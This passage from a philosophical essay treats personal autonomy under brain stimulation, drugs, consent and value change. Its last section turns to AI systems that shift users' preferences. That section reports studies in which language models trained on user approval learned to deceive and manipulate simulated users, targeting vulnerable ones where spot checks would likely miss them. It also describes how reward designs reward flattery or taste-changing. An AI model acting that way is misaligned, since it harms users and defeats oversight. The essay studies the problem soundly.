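A stimulator can also affect a patient's capacity to decide about the stimulator. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a Dutch man of 62 with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. His doctors tried a mood stabiliser, which did not help, and judged him mentally incompetent. When they adjusted the current, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but his physical symptoms grew so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that relieved both the mania and the physical symptoms.

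The patient could go to a nursing home without stimulation, severely disabled but mentally well, or to a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors concluded that he was competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose to have it on. He then went to a long-stay ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal committal, as he wished.

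The patient made his decision in a state the doctors had chosen. They chose it because he was competent in it, which is reasonable, since a man whose mania has led him into debt is badly placed to judge whether to remain manic. Richter reports that Felicitas Kraemer thinks the patient may have felt more authentic when stimulated and found his other life alienating. Richter considers this speculative because it rests on her interpretation of the case, not on the patient's own testimony. The patient might simply have wanted to walk. Walter Glannon finds a paradox in an autonomous decision that takes away the capacity to make later ones, including whether to continue the stimulation.

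Either way, he would have lost much of the authorship of his life. Confined to bed, he could have made decisions but would have had little power to carry them out. On the ward he could act, but his mania distorted his judgement. At least he chose between these lives himself, while he could think clearly about both.

The case also counts against the idea that direct interventions must be worse than indirect ones. His doctors could have restored his judgement at any time by turning the current down, and then asked him whether he still wanted to live this way. If parents teach a child to distrust her own opinions, nobody can suspend the effects when she is an adult to ask what she thinks of them, even though her upbringing was indirect and may have required her to take part.

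### A little happier

The Dutch patient accepted mania in exchange for being able to move. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety wanted a different stimulation setting because of how it felt. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by the Tübingen neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, discusses his case, and Nautilus describes it in detail.

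The stimulation had already eased the patient's symptoms. When he came to have the battery changed, Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate how he felt out of ten at each setting.

| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At four volts he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five, his ecstasy was almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on three volts, which put both his happiness and his anxiety at roughly normal levels. But the next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks.

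Synofzik refused, telling the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to vary and for good events to feel good. The patient gave in and agreed to return for check-ups, but soon stopped coming. In their article, Synofzik and his colleagues say that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels because a patient wants them to, and that patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker. They don't think it is necessarily unethical to make people happier by stimulation, but they object that it costs a lot and nobody has shown that it benefits the people who receive it.

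Frank answers that few laymen understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. This overstates the patient's expertise. He had felt the effect of four volts only briefly, in a hospital, and knew very little about what a month of it would be like. But we can't dismiss his request as a product of euphoria, because he made it the day after, at a setting that left him close to normal.

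Synofzik's reasons also differ in kind. A doctor can refuse a treatment because it is costly and unproven without thinking he knows better than the patient how to live. But if he refuses because people ought to have natural ups and downs, he is relying on an ideal of emotional life that the patient may not share. That is closer to strong paternalism, though a mild case of it, since Synofzik was withholding a treatment, not imposing one. His refusal mattered more than it would have with antidepressants, because a patient who wants more from those can take an extra pill, however unwisely, while this man needed another doctor.

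Asked whether the extra volt would have made his life less his own, the neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, might say that it would have added the wrong thing. She tells Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that what happens after that is up to them. One patient with a past drinking problem went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that this feeling would not come and that the patient would have to find something to replace her symptoms herself.

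Mayberg's rival Thomas Schläpfer thinks depression is fundamentally an inability to feel pleasure, and that pleasure and desire drive people to work towards goals. If he is right, giving a depressed person more pleasure can also give her more control over her life. But more pleasure is not always better, as the American woman's two years with her button show. At three volts, the German patient may have had as much authorship of his life as any setting could give him, while at four he might have been too contented to notice what was going wrong. This is a guess about one man, who may have wanted only a small increase.

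What brain stimulation changes in a person may matter more than its use of an electric current. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) distinguish three ways in which stimulation might help people with anorexia, by acting on their desires, their self-control or their emotions, and argue that the patient's autonomy depends on which of these it acts on. In Mara's case, stimulation could remove her craving for cigarettes, help her stick to her limit of three a day, or stop her minding that she smokes twenty. More self-control would help her carry out her own decision. Removing the craving would also help, though it would go further than she had planned. But if she stopped minding, she would lose her reason to change and might not think to ask for it back.

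### Has anyone become a different person?

A greater fear about brain stimulation is that it unintentionally turns patients into different people. Richter quotes patients with Parkinson's who told researchers "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll." *Losing Meaning* lists other reports, including increased impulsiveness, loss of vitality and changes in libido.

"Deflating the 'DBS Causes Personality Changes' Bubble", by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, questioned how much such reports show. According to UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018), the article found little robust evidence of such changes across more than 1,500 papers, though ethicists had written a great deal about them. The Decision Lab cautions that the papers deal with different uses of stimulation, so it is risky to generalise over them. The lack of good evidence also doesn't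 show that stimulation leaves personality unchanged, since few researchers may have looked carefully.

Harmful mental effects do occur in some patients, as the Dutch case shows. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, argues that it is futile to deny them, but acknowledges that the findings are ambiguous and that experienced centres with many patients tend to report milder effects. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports on EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial that compared medication alone with medication plus stimulation in people with early complications of Parkinson's. Stimulation reduced their mood swings and the behavioural side effects of their drugs. If a patient seems different after the operation, her medication may therefore have changed her more than the stimulation did.

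Later work has not settled how common personality change is. *Losing Meaning* (2021) still calls it a matter of debate and asks for research into whether stimulation causes the changes that do occur. Richter, writing in September 2026, also asks for more empirical work, and cites Robyn Bluhm and colleagues, who think philosophers have paid too much attention to extreme cases. They would rather start with what patients say about the more ordinary difficulties of adjusting to the device.

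Even clear evidence that a patient had changed would not establish whether they had lost authorship of their life. Leentjens and colleagues point out that nearly everyone has to revise their sense of who they are, for example after a divorce. They think the ethical question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. Someone whose life has revolved around washing her hands may feel that she is finally pursuing her own plans.

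This is sensible advice for a clinic, but a patient's feeling of liberation is imperfect evidence, because the current may also have produced the feeling. We can check it in ways we could not with Beth. The patient can say before the operation what she hopes to become, and afterwards her doctors can turn the current down and ask her again. If she approves of the change in both states, it is much harder to argue that her approval is only an effect of the device.

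### Calm from a pill

*Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008) compares three people who keep their composure under stress. One was born calm, another became calm after a long psychological journey, and the third takes Paxil, a drug for depression and anxiety. Bostrom supposes that the resulting state of mind is the same in all three. He then asks how much each person's composure adds to their *dignity*, a kind of personal excellence, such as being noble or worthy of respect, that is distinct from well-being. His answer depends on whether the composure is really the person's own.

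It is unclear at first whether the Paxil user's calm belongs more to her or to the drug. Bostrom thinks several facts would incline us to regard her calm self as her true self and her anxious self as the aberration: she can always get the drug, she uses it consistently, she chose to take it, and that choice reflects her deepest wishes and fits her picture of herself.

Bostrom argues that a trait somebody chooses to acquire by technology could be more authentically hers than one she was born with, if the two are equally permanent and equally well integrated with the rest of her character. We may think that calm belongs more to a person who grew into it than to one who was born with it, because the first person's calm came from her own choices, thinking and experience. If choice makes a trait more one's own, the same could be true of a trait chosen through technology. Bostrom also allows that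 growth may deserve extra credit for the effort it took.

As a claim about authorship, this seems right, since nobody chooses the temperament she is born with. But choosing a drug involves far fewer of a person's own judgements than years of growth do. The woman who took the long journey repeatedly decided which worries to take seriously, and her calm reflects those decisions. The Paxil user decided that she wanted to be calm, but the drug determined which worries went away. Leon Kass, a critic of enhancement whom Bostrom cites, similarly argues that when we improve ourselves by ordinary effort, we can understand from our own experience how the means produce the result. The Paxil user could recover some of this judgement and understanding by watching what the drug does to her and changing the dose, or by giving it up if she finds that she no longer worries about things she should worry about.

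Bostrom's claim also applies only to people who really choose. He borrows from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai the idea that "unresisting adaptability" is the opposite of dignity. If someone takes a drug that sharpens her thinking because it is fashionable or slickly advertised, her taking it has no dignity, even if the drug later helps her see through advertisements. Neither does refusing it out of conformity or laziness. Bostrom worries most about people who use drugs to fit in and become so well adjusted that they lose their ideals and their capacity to rebel against bad conditions.

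This is a better guide than the distinction between direct and indirect means. If Mara asked for Paxil because her head teacher preferred cheerful staff, the change would reflect little of her own judgement, and the same would be true if she took a course in cheerfulness for that reason. Bostrom's warning also applies to her third offer. She might want the treatment because she has thought about her novel and found that it no longer matters to her, or because she is tired of being the only dissatisfied person in the staff room.

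In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), Charles Rubin objects that Kolnai would not have accepted any of this. Kolnai thought that being able to endure what one gets, even without growing to like it, was more important than getting what one likes. On Rubin's reading, true dignity arises only in how we come to terms with things we did not choose, so a person who could redesign herself at will would have no dignity because she would have nothing unchosen to come to terms with.

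Rubin is probably right about Kolnai, and his objection applies to Mara's treatment, which would make her like the life she has so that she doesn't have to endure it. It applies less well to Paxil, because someone who takes a pill to stay calm at her mother's bedside still has to come to terms with her mother's death. People who could change much more about themselves than we can would presumably still lose friends and fail at things they cared about.

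### The freedom to fall

Because Mara takes her drug every morning, she has some chance to reconsider. In "Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine" (2012), Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine an intervention that gives no such chance. Their *God Machine* is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If somebody is about to do something gravely immoral, such as murder, the machine alters his intention, and he believes he has changed his mind. It does nothing about small lies and other minor wrongs.

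The article is partly a reply to John Harris, who objected in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011) to earlier proposals to make people more moral by biomedical means. He borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that people who could not do wrong would have no choice about doing right, so doing it would not be virtuous. He favours moral improvement through education and better reasoning, which leave people free to ignore what they have learned.

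Savulescu and Persson point out that the machine would interfere only with people who formed a gravely immoral intention. Suppose that Ruth has never seriously thought of killing anybody. All her decisions are her own, and she treats her neighbours well for the same reasons as before. She can no longer become a murderer, but it is hard to see how that makes her kindness any less her own doing. Like a slave whose master would overrule some choices the slave never makes, she has fewer options than she thinks, but she has no good reason to want the missing ones.

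Harris's objection is stronger when the machine does interfere. Suppose Victor has decided to poison his brother and is reaching for the cup when the machine makes the plan seem a bad idea to him, so he pours the tea away. If a policeman had grabbed his arm instead, Victor would have known that the decision was his and that someone had stopped him. The machine replaces the decision itself. Victor may even be proud of having pulled back, although he didn't do so himself. He also loses the chance to learn something terrible about himself from being caught, or something hopeful from really changing his mind.

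That is a loss of authorship, and in this respect a worse one than arrest would cause. It may still be worth accepting, because Victor's brother is alive. Savulescu and Persson hold that freedom is only one value among others, and many people would agree that preventing murder justifies the loss if the machine never made a mistake and no gentler method would work. Raz, who thought autonomy valuable only when used to pursue what is good, could add that the authorship Victor loses had no value.

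But this defence depends on there being a victim. The machine changes people's intentions for the sake of others, so it isn't tuning, and its designers need not claim that Victor's life goes better for him. Suppose a similar machine changed Mara's intention whenever she was about to light a fourth cigarette, and left her believing she had changed her own mind. It would serve a limit she had set herself, and she would probably live longer. But there would be no victim to protect, and she would credit herself with self-control she didn't have. If she wanted help, a device that strengthened her resolve, or one that told her when it had intervened, could protect her lungs just as well and give her a truer idea of what she had done.

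## Consent beforehand and approval afterwards

The machine that stopped Mara from wanting a fourth cigarette would be less objectionable if she had asked for it. Her agreement would probably mean that nobody had wronged her. It might also make the change part of a life of her own making, but not necessarily, since people can freely choose lives in which they then decide very little. Controllers who never asked her may still point out that she approves of the change now, or claim that she would have agreed if she had known more.

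### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes. Most readers think the crew are respecting his wishes.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggests why. Suppose you promise a friend that you'll never give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. He can't release you by begging, because addiction clouds his judgement, as extraordinary temptation clouds Ulysses's. But most of us think a person whose judgement isn't clouded can always release someone from a promise made to him.

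Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a "Ulysses contract". Someone with bipolar disorder asks her doctors, while she is well, to treat her the next time she becomes manic, even if she then refuses. This is easiest to defend if she has the same values after the mania as before it, because the doctors can then act on the values she holds whenever she can think clearly, without having to choose between two sets.

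If Mara asks the experts to hide her cigarettes, she is doing what Ulysses did. The treatment is different because she would be consenting to acquire a new desire, whereas Ulysses consented to be restrained so that a new desire would not take over his life. His example supports her right to bind herself, but it is little help in deciding whether she can authorise a change in the values that would give her reason to bind herself.

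### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs. He regards his ideals as essential to him, so if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he does lose his ideals, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

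Parfit thinks the wife might well feel that her husband can't release her from her promise. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares this to the history of a nation, which we sometimes divide into successive nations such as Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. If the connections have become weak enough, the wife may see her cynical husband as a successor to the young man she married, and think he is trying to release her from a promise she made to someone else.

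Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit also thinks a person can bind only his present self. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife as well, so her promise may no longer bind her. And if her husband's change of ideals is like a death, she is now his widow, while the document requires his wife's consent. More seriously, Beck argues that the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, projects and traits. His wife made her promise to the whole young man, so the older one keeps some right to release her.

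The young man's claim to authority over his later life therefore looks weak on either description. If the older man is still the same person, he is of sound mind and can change his plans. If he is someone else, the young man is giving away another person's land. It may be good for the peasants to have the land, but that is a reason to give it to them whatever the young man wanted.

Mara's consent to the treatment has a similar weakness. The more the surgeons change her, the more her consent resembles consent on behalf of someone else. But she would keep her memories, her friends and most of her habits, so her decision to have the treatment could be part of her own life, as a decision to emigrate would be.

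Mara also has an advantage over the nobleman. He tried to stop his later values from taking effect, so if his wife keeps her promise, he will spend his remaining years bound by a decision he now rejects. Mara's later self would have no such complaint, but the treatment could prevent complaints whether or not it was good for her.

### One change or any change

Suppose Mara signs a form allowing her surgeons to make whatever changes they judge best, rather than agreeing to one particular change. Patients sometimes give doctors this kind of permission, but usually for treating something like an appendix or a knee. They keep the values by which they will later judge what the doctor did, whereas Mara's surgeons would also be working on those values.

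The surgeons might still ask her before each operation. In March they ask whether she would like to care less about writing, and she agrees. In June she no longer needs long hours to herself, so she agrees to become fonder of company. By the following spring she has agreed to stop caring about chemistry, although she would have refused the whole series if they had offered it at the start. She consented to every step, but the surgeons decided what to offer her and when. If they had made different offers, she might have agreed just as willingly to changes that made her a hermit.

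People also change gradually in ordinary life, and some end up living in ways they would once have hated. But they are usually responding to what they encounter, and nobody has planned the changes for them. Consent to a single, known change gives a controller much less of this kind of power, because Mara can compare how she is now with how she will be afterwards.

A right to stop the changes or to have her old desires back would protect her if something went wrong, for instance if contentment made her careless with her pupils. It would protect her less if the treatment worked, because the surgeons would have removed her main reason for wanting to use it. They might truthfully tell her that none of their last thousand patients had asked for a reversal, but we would expect that whether the treatment was wonderful or merely prevented regret.

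The surgeons couldn't solve this problem by promising to leave her opinion of the treatment alone, because that opinion depends on what else she wants. Once she stops caring about writing, she has little reason to want the wish back, even if nobody has tampered with her views on surgery.

A treatment that wore off would be a better safeguard. Suppose it lasted a year, and Mara had to spend a month with her old desires before she could renew it. She would then decide with her original values, while remembering what the year had been like. If she renewed it every time, the tuned life would be much more her own doing than if she had signed once and never wanted to reconsider.

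### Approval that the controller produced

Surgeons who tuned Mara secretly could not appeal to her consent, but they might point to her gratitude. In "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives great weight to people's approval of their own lives. He distinguishes what a person merely wants from her *critical interests*, the things she should want because they would make her life better. He argues that nothing improves her life in this sense unless she *endorses* it, or judges it valuable. On this view, a government that forced an atheist to pray would not make the atheist's life better, even if prayer were valuable.

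Dworkin appeals to integrity, arguing that a life at odds with a person's own convictions can't be better for her than one at peace with them. *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2009) rejects this argument. It also claims that, for some important mistakes people make in their lives, the endorsement constraint either gives verdicts that are impossible to believe or covers so little that it permits paternalism Dworkin hoped to exclude. For example, a man might be so sure of his own worthlessness that he sees no value in his daughter's affection, but it is hard to believe that her affection does nothing to improve his life.

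The same article argues that the constraint can't be applied sensibly to people who change their minds about the value of their lives. A monk might endorse his vocation for thirty years, then decide at sixty that it was a waste. If only his approval at the time counts, his considered view of his whole life is irrelevant. If only his latest view counts, a few months of low mood could make thirty good years worthless. If approval at any time is enough, a controller could meet the constraint by getting him to approve afterwards.

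Dworkin tried to avoid that last result. He accepted that making a child practise music may improve her life if she later endorses it, but he denied that endorsement is genuine when it comes from hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) objects that he lets later approval count and then arbitrarily limits when it does. It also points out that people hold many convictions without much reflection, and that the law inevitably helps to shape them.

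So we can't ask for endorsement that nobody has influenced. But on Dworkin's view, endorsement is necessary for something to improve a person's life, yet doesn't make worthless things valuable. Surgeons who cause Mara to endorse something still have to show that it is good.

A patient's approval afterwards doesn't help show that a change was good for her either. Suppose 90% of patients would approve of a change whether it was good or bad. A patient's approval would then be no evidence of which kind she had received. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving long hours of philosophy, may be grateful to him. But the brainwashers could have made her just as grateful for a life of golf, so her gratitude is no evidence that philosophy suits her better.

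Education is different because it often leaves people ungrateful. Many adults still resent their childhood piano lessons, so if another adult is glad of hers, that is some evidence that the lessons did her good.

Approval after recovery from addiction can be better evidence. Suppose friends lock away Jane's drugs against her wishes, and five years later she thanks them for saving her career and her marriage. She already valued both while taking the drugs, so her friends did not have to give her new values to win her approval. She remembers the craving and knows what she gave up, and her colleagues can confirm that she thinks more clearly now. If she had instead become grateful but indifferent to her job and her husband, we should suspect that the treatment had removed her complaints along with her craving.

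Jane's approval is evidence that her life has gone better, but it doesn't make her friends' decision her own. Still, if she keeps refusing drugs for reasons she understands, her sobriety will become more and more her own work, even though her friends began it.

### What she would have agreed to

If Mara has neither agreed nor approved, her surgeons can still say that she would have agreed. Sometimes this is a good defence. A doctor can't ask an unconscious accident victim whether to operate, but he knows that nearly everyone in her position would want him to. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin uses hypothetical consent of this kind to distinguish justified from unjustified paternalism.

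Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Saying that Mara would agree doesn't mean she has exercised her judgement. At most, we learn what her values support, and only if the person we imagine agreeing has those values.

If Mara is missing one ordinary fact, such as that her lungs are failing, we can easily imagine the same woman knowing it. But to be fully informed about the treatment, she would have to know what it is like to want quiet evenings more than anything she could write, and perhaps nobody can know this without wanting them that much. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it changes what we care about and we can't know what it is like until we have it.

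Even an adviser who had lived both lives would need values by which to compare them. She may remember the tuned life as pleasant and empty if she has kept Mara's ambition, or the novel as nine years of guilt if she has the tuned desires. If we give her a mixture of the two, we have to decide how much of each to include, and the surgeons could choose the proportions that produce the answer they want.

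For the adviser's agreement to count, she would have to start from what Mara cares about now and depart from it only to correct what Mara could recognise as mistakes. Mara might realise, for instance, that she had wanted to finish the novel mainly to impress a teacher who died years ago. The adviser would also have to say what Mara should do, not just report that she herself had enjoyed the tuned life more.

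Such an adviser could show that the treatment was faithful to Mara's values. But if the surgeons acted on that advice without asking Mara, she would have no more part in the decision than the diner whose host always orders for her. Since Mara is awake and able to listen, the surgeons should tell her what the adviser knows and let her decide.

### Choosing which values to choose by

Even with all the facts, Mara may find that her answer depends on which of her values she uses. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) discusses this problem for nudges, many of which aim to make people better off by their own judgment. This standard is clear enough when a nudge helps people get what they already want, as a good road sign does, or overcome a lack of self-control. But people might be content with the results of either of two opposite nudges, or a nudge might create the preferences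 they later use to judge it.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty with life-changing decisions. The standard doesn't pick out one answer, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They suggest that welfare criteria might settle the matter, but acknowledge serious questions about whether the alternatives are comparable. Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring too, as he had feared, but he was happy.

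*Choosing for Changing Selves* offers a method for such decisions, which Pettigrew worked out after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adopting. He proposes to treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. He would use his present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, but rate how good it is by a weighted average of all the selves' values. According to a University of Bristol project summary, most of the work is deciding how to set the weights.

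To see why, suppose Mara's present values rate the untuned life 8 and the tuned life 2, while her tuned values would rate them 3 and 9. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight on her present values, and 1 − *w* the weight on her tuned values.

| | Present values | Tuned values | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned life | 8 | 3 | 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w* |
| Tuned life | 2 | 9 | 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w* |

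The totals are equal when *w* is 0.5. The untuned life scores higher when *w* is 0.7, by 6.5 to 4.1, and the tuned life scores higher when *w* is 0.3, by 6.9 to 4.5.

Mara can't use her present values to set *w* neutrally, because by those values the tuned ones are a side effect of surgery and deserve very little weight. By her tuned values, the weights should be reversed, because her ambition was a source of misery that she is lucky to have lost. Weighting both equally seems fair but produces a tie in this example. We could weight values by how long she would hold them, which favours the tuned ones if she has the treatment soon and lives to eighty. Or we could follow Parfit and give less weight to selves less closely connected to her present self, which favours her present values. Each rule depends on a view about what matters in a life, and Mara could reasonably reject any of them.

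The ratings also need a common scale, because a method that counts strength of feeling gives an advantage to whoever can increase it. If the surgeons made her new desires twice as strong, and we doubled the ratings in the second column to match, the tuned life would score higher whenever *w* was below two-thirds.

On another view, Mara's existing attachments matter in a way that merely possible ones don't. If she refuses the treatment, her tuned values will never exist, so nobody will be disappointed that she didn't live by them. We might then judge each life only by values she would hold at some time in it. The untuned life would score 8 whatever *w* was, and the tuned life would beat it only if *w* was below one-seventh. This view also explains why a loving parent wouldn't exchange her attachment to her child for a more satisfying hobby, and why many people would refuse Arneson's pill.

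But giving existing attachments special standing protects whatever a person already cares about. It would protect a Delta's fear of books. If Mara had received the treatment last year, it would also protect her love of quiet evenings against anyone who offered to restore her wish to write. To avoid this, we could give special standing only to attachments a person has formed through her own judgement. That would favour the nine years Mara has chosen to spend on her novel, but it assumes that self-authorship has value, which Mara might not accept once her values had been tuned.

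Mara's surgeons could know what each life would contain, and how satisfied she would be in it, without knowing what *w* should be. If there is a correct weight, they would need more than medicine and psychology to find it. If there isn't, they have no expertise on the question, and if they set the weight, they would be making a choice she could have made.

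## AI systems that shape what people want

Mara's fourth offer is an AI assistant whose suggestions would gradually shift her tastes. Many people already use systems that do some of this. The methods used to train these systems can lead them to change what people want, even if the companies that build them don't intend it.

### How a system gains by changing its users

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to favour the actions with the highest rewards. If the reward measures how satisfied users are, the system can get the same reward by getting better at giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

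Suppose Mara likes demanding novels, and in 70% of weeks her AI assistant finds her one she enjoys. It could instead spend five weeks recommending crime serials. She would enjoy none of them, but by the end she would have acquired the taste, and the assistant could then please her in 95% of weeks. Over T weeks, serving her present taste gives her 0.7T good weeks on average, while changing it first gives her 0.95(T − 5). Changing her taste therefore gives her more good weeks if T is greater than 19.

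| Weeks counted | Serve her present taste | Change it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 4.75 |
| 19 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 52 | 36.4 | 44.65 |

So a system that maximised Mara's satisfaction over a year would change her taste, but one that maximised it over ten weeks would not. If half of the suggestions during the five weeks pleased her, the change would make up for her lost satisfaction after 9 weeks instead of 19. A shift that she hardly notices would therefore add more to her total satisfaction than one that annoys her.

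This shows only that such a strategy would be advantageous, not that training would produce it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked fifty random users' conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence of what training can teach a model but not of how real people would respond.

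### Which Mara should it satisfy?

Engineers usually describe what they want from a system with a single reward function, which gives a score to every outcome. That works badly if the person doing the scoring starts to judge outcomes differently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes. At each step, the world is in some state *s* and the person is in some "cognitive state" *θ*, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both. Each *θ* has its own reward function, R*θ*, so the same event may score well by the person's current reward function and badly by the one she will have next year, and the designer has to decide which to use.

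In the main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100, but if it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he will rate further exposure at +100. Bob's current and later selves disagree at every step about what the AI should do, and no policy is best by both their standards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for the AI to serve such a person well.

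| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changing her pays, given enough time |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Her old values can bind her after she has given them up |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
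| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of her values unchanged | Often the AI may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Some bad influence works at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
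| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Often the AI may do nothing |

Systems that recommend videos or products come closest to using real-time reward, since they count clicks as they happen. By this measure, the AI should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps, because it loses 100 on the first, recovers it on the second and gains 100 on the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who can change once and not change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours the change. In the example of the novels, 0.95 is higher than 0.7, so maximising real-time reward leaves Mara's taste alone only if the period is short enough.

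Final reward is worse, because the later Bob approves even of the first step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward. People compare finished answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer, so it may learn to win them over by flattery or hiding information.

Judging everything by a person's initial values can keep them in a life they hate, even though it may seem to protect Mara's wish to write. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every day of it −10. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, it would work to keep him one.

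Designers also can't solve the problem just by making the system short-sighted. Clickbait attracts people immediately, but they later lose trust in the website. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows the AI to follow a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes. Oddly, the better a system is at changing people, the less the rule lets it do for them, because the rule also counts the ratings of versions who would exist only if the AI manipulated the person. If the assistant could make Mara despise novels,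 the Mara who despised them could veto its help with chapter twelve.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's story would also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one about a boy who hates practising the violin and comes to love it. Their model includes what each version of a person would approve of, but not whether the change came about through practice, evidence or deception. If that matters to whether a desire is one's own, as reasons-based accounts imply, no rule based only on those evaluations can reliably distinguish the violin teacher's influence from the conspiracy website's.

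*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this work and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers need a way to evaluate changes in preference rather than prevent them. As with nudges, this doesn't mean every particular influence is unavoidable. An assistant will affect Mara somehow, but its developers choose whether to reward it for her satisfaction this week or over the next ten years.

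### Beliefs, behaviour and desires

An assistant might convince Mara that smoking is damaging her lungs, get her to skip tonight's cigarette, or stop her wanting one. These are changes in belief, behaviour and desire, and any of them can happen without the others. Many smokers, for example, know what cigarettes do and still smoke. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures belief and behaviour separately, and distinguishes people whose opinion grew stronger from people who changed sides. But it counts changes of preference as changes of belief, so we could not use its measure to tell whether an AI had changed someone's beliefs or their preferences.

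The largest recent experiments concern opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After a further eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

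A later study tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. There is therefore no sign that AI made people more generous, although it persuaded them to give more on the day.

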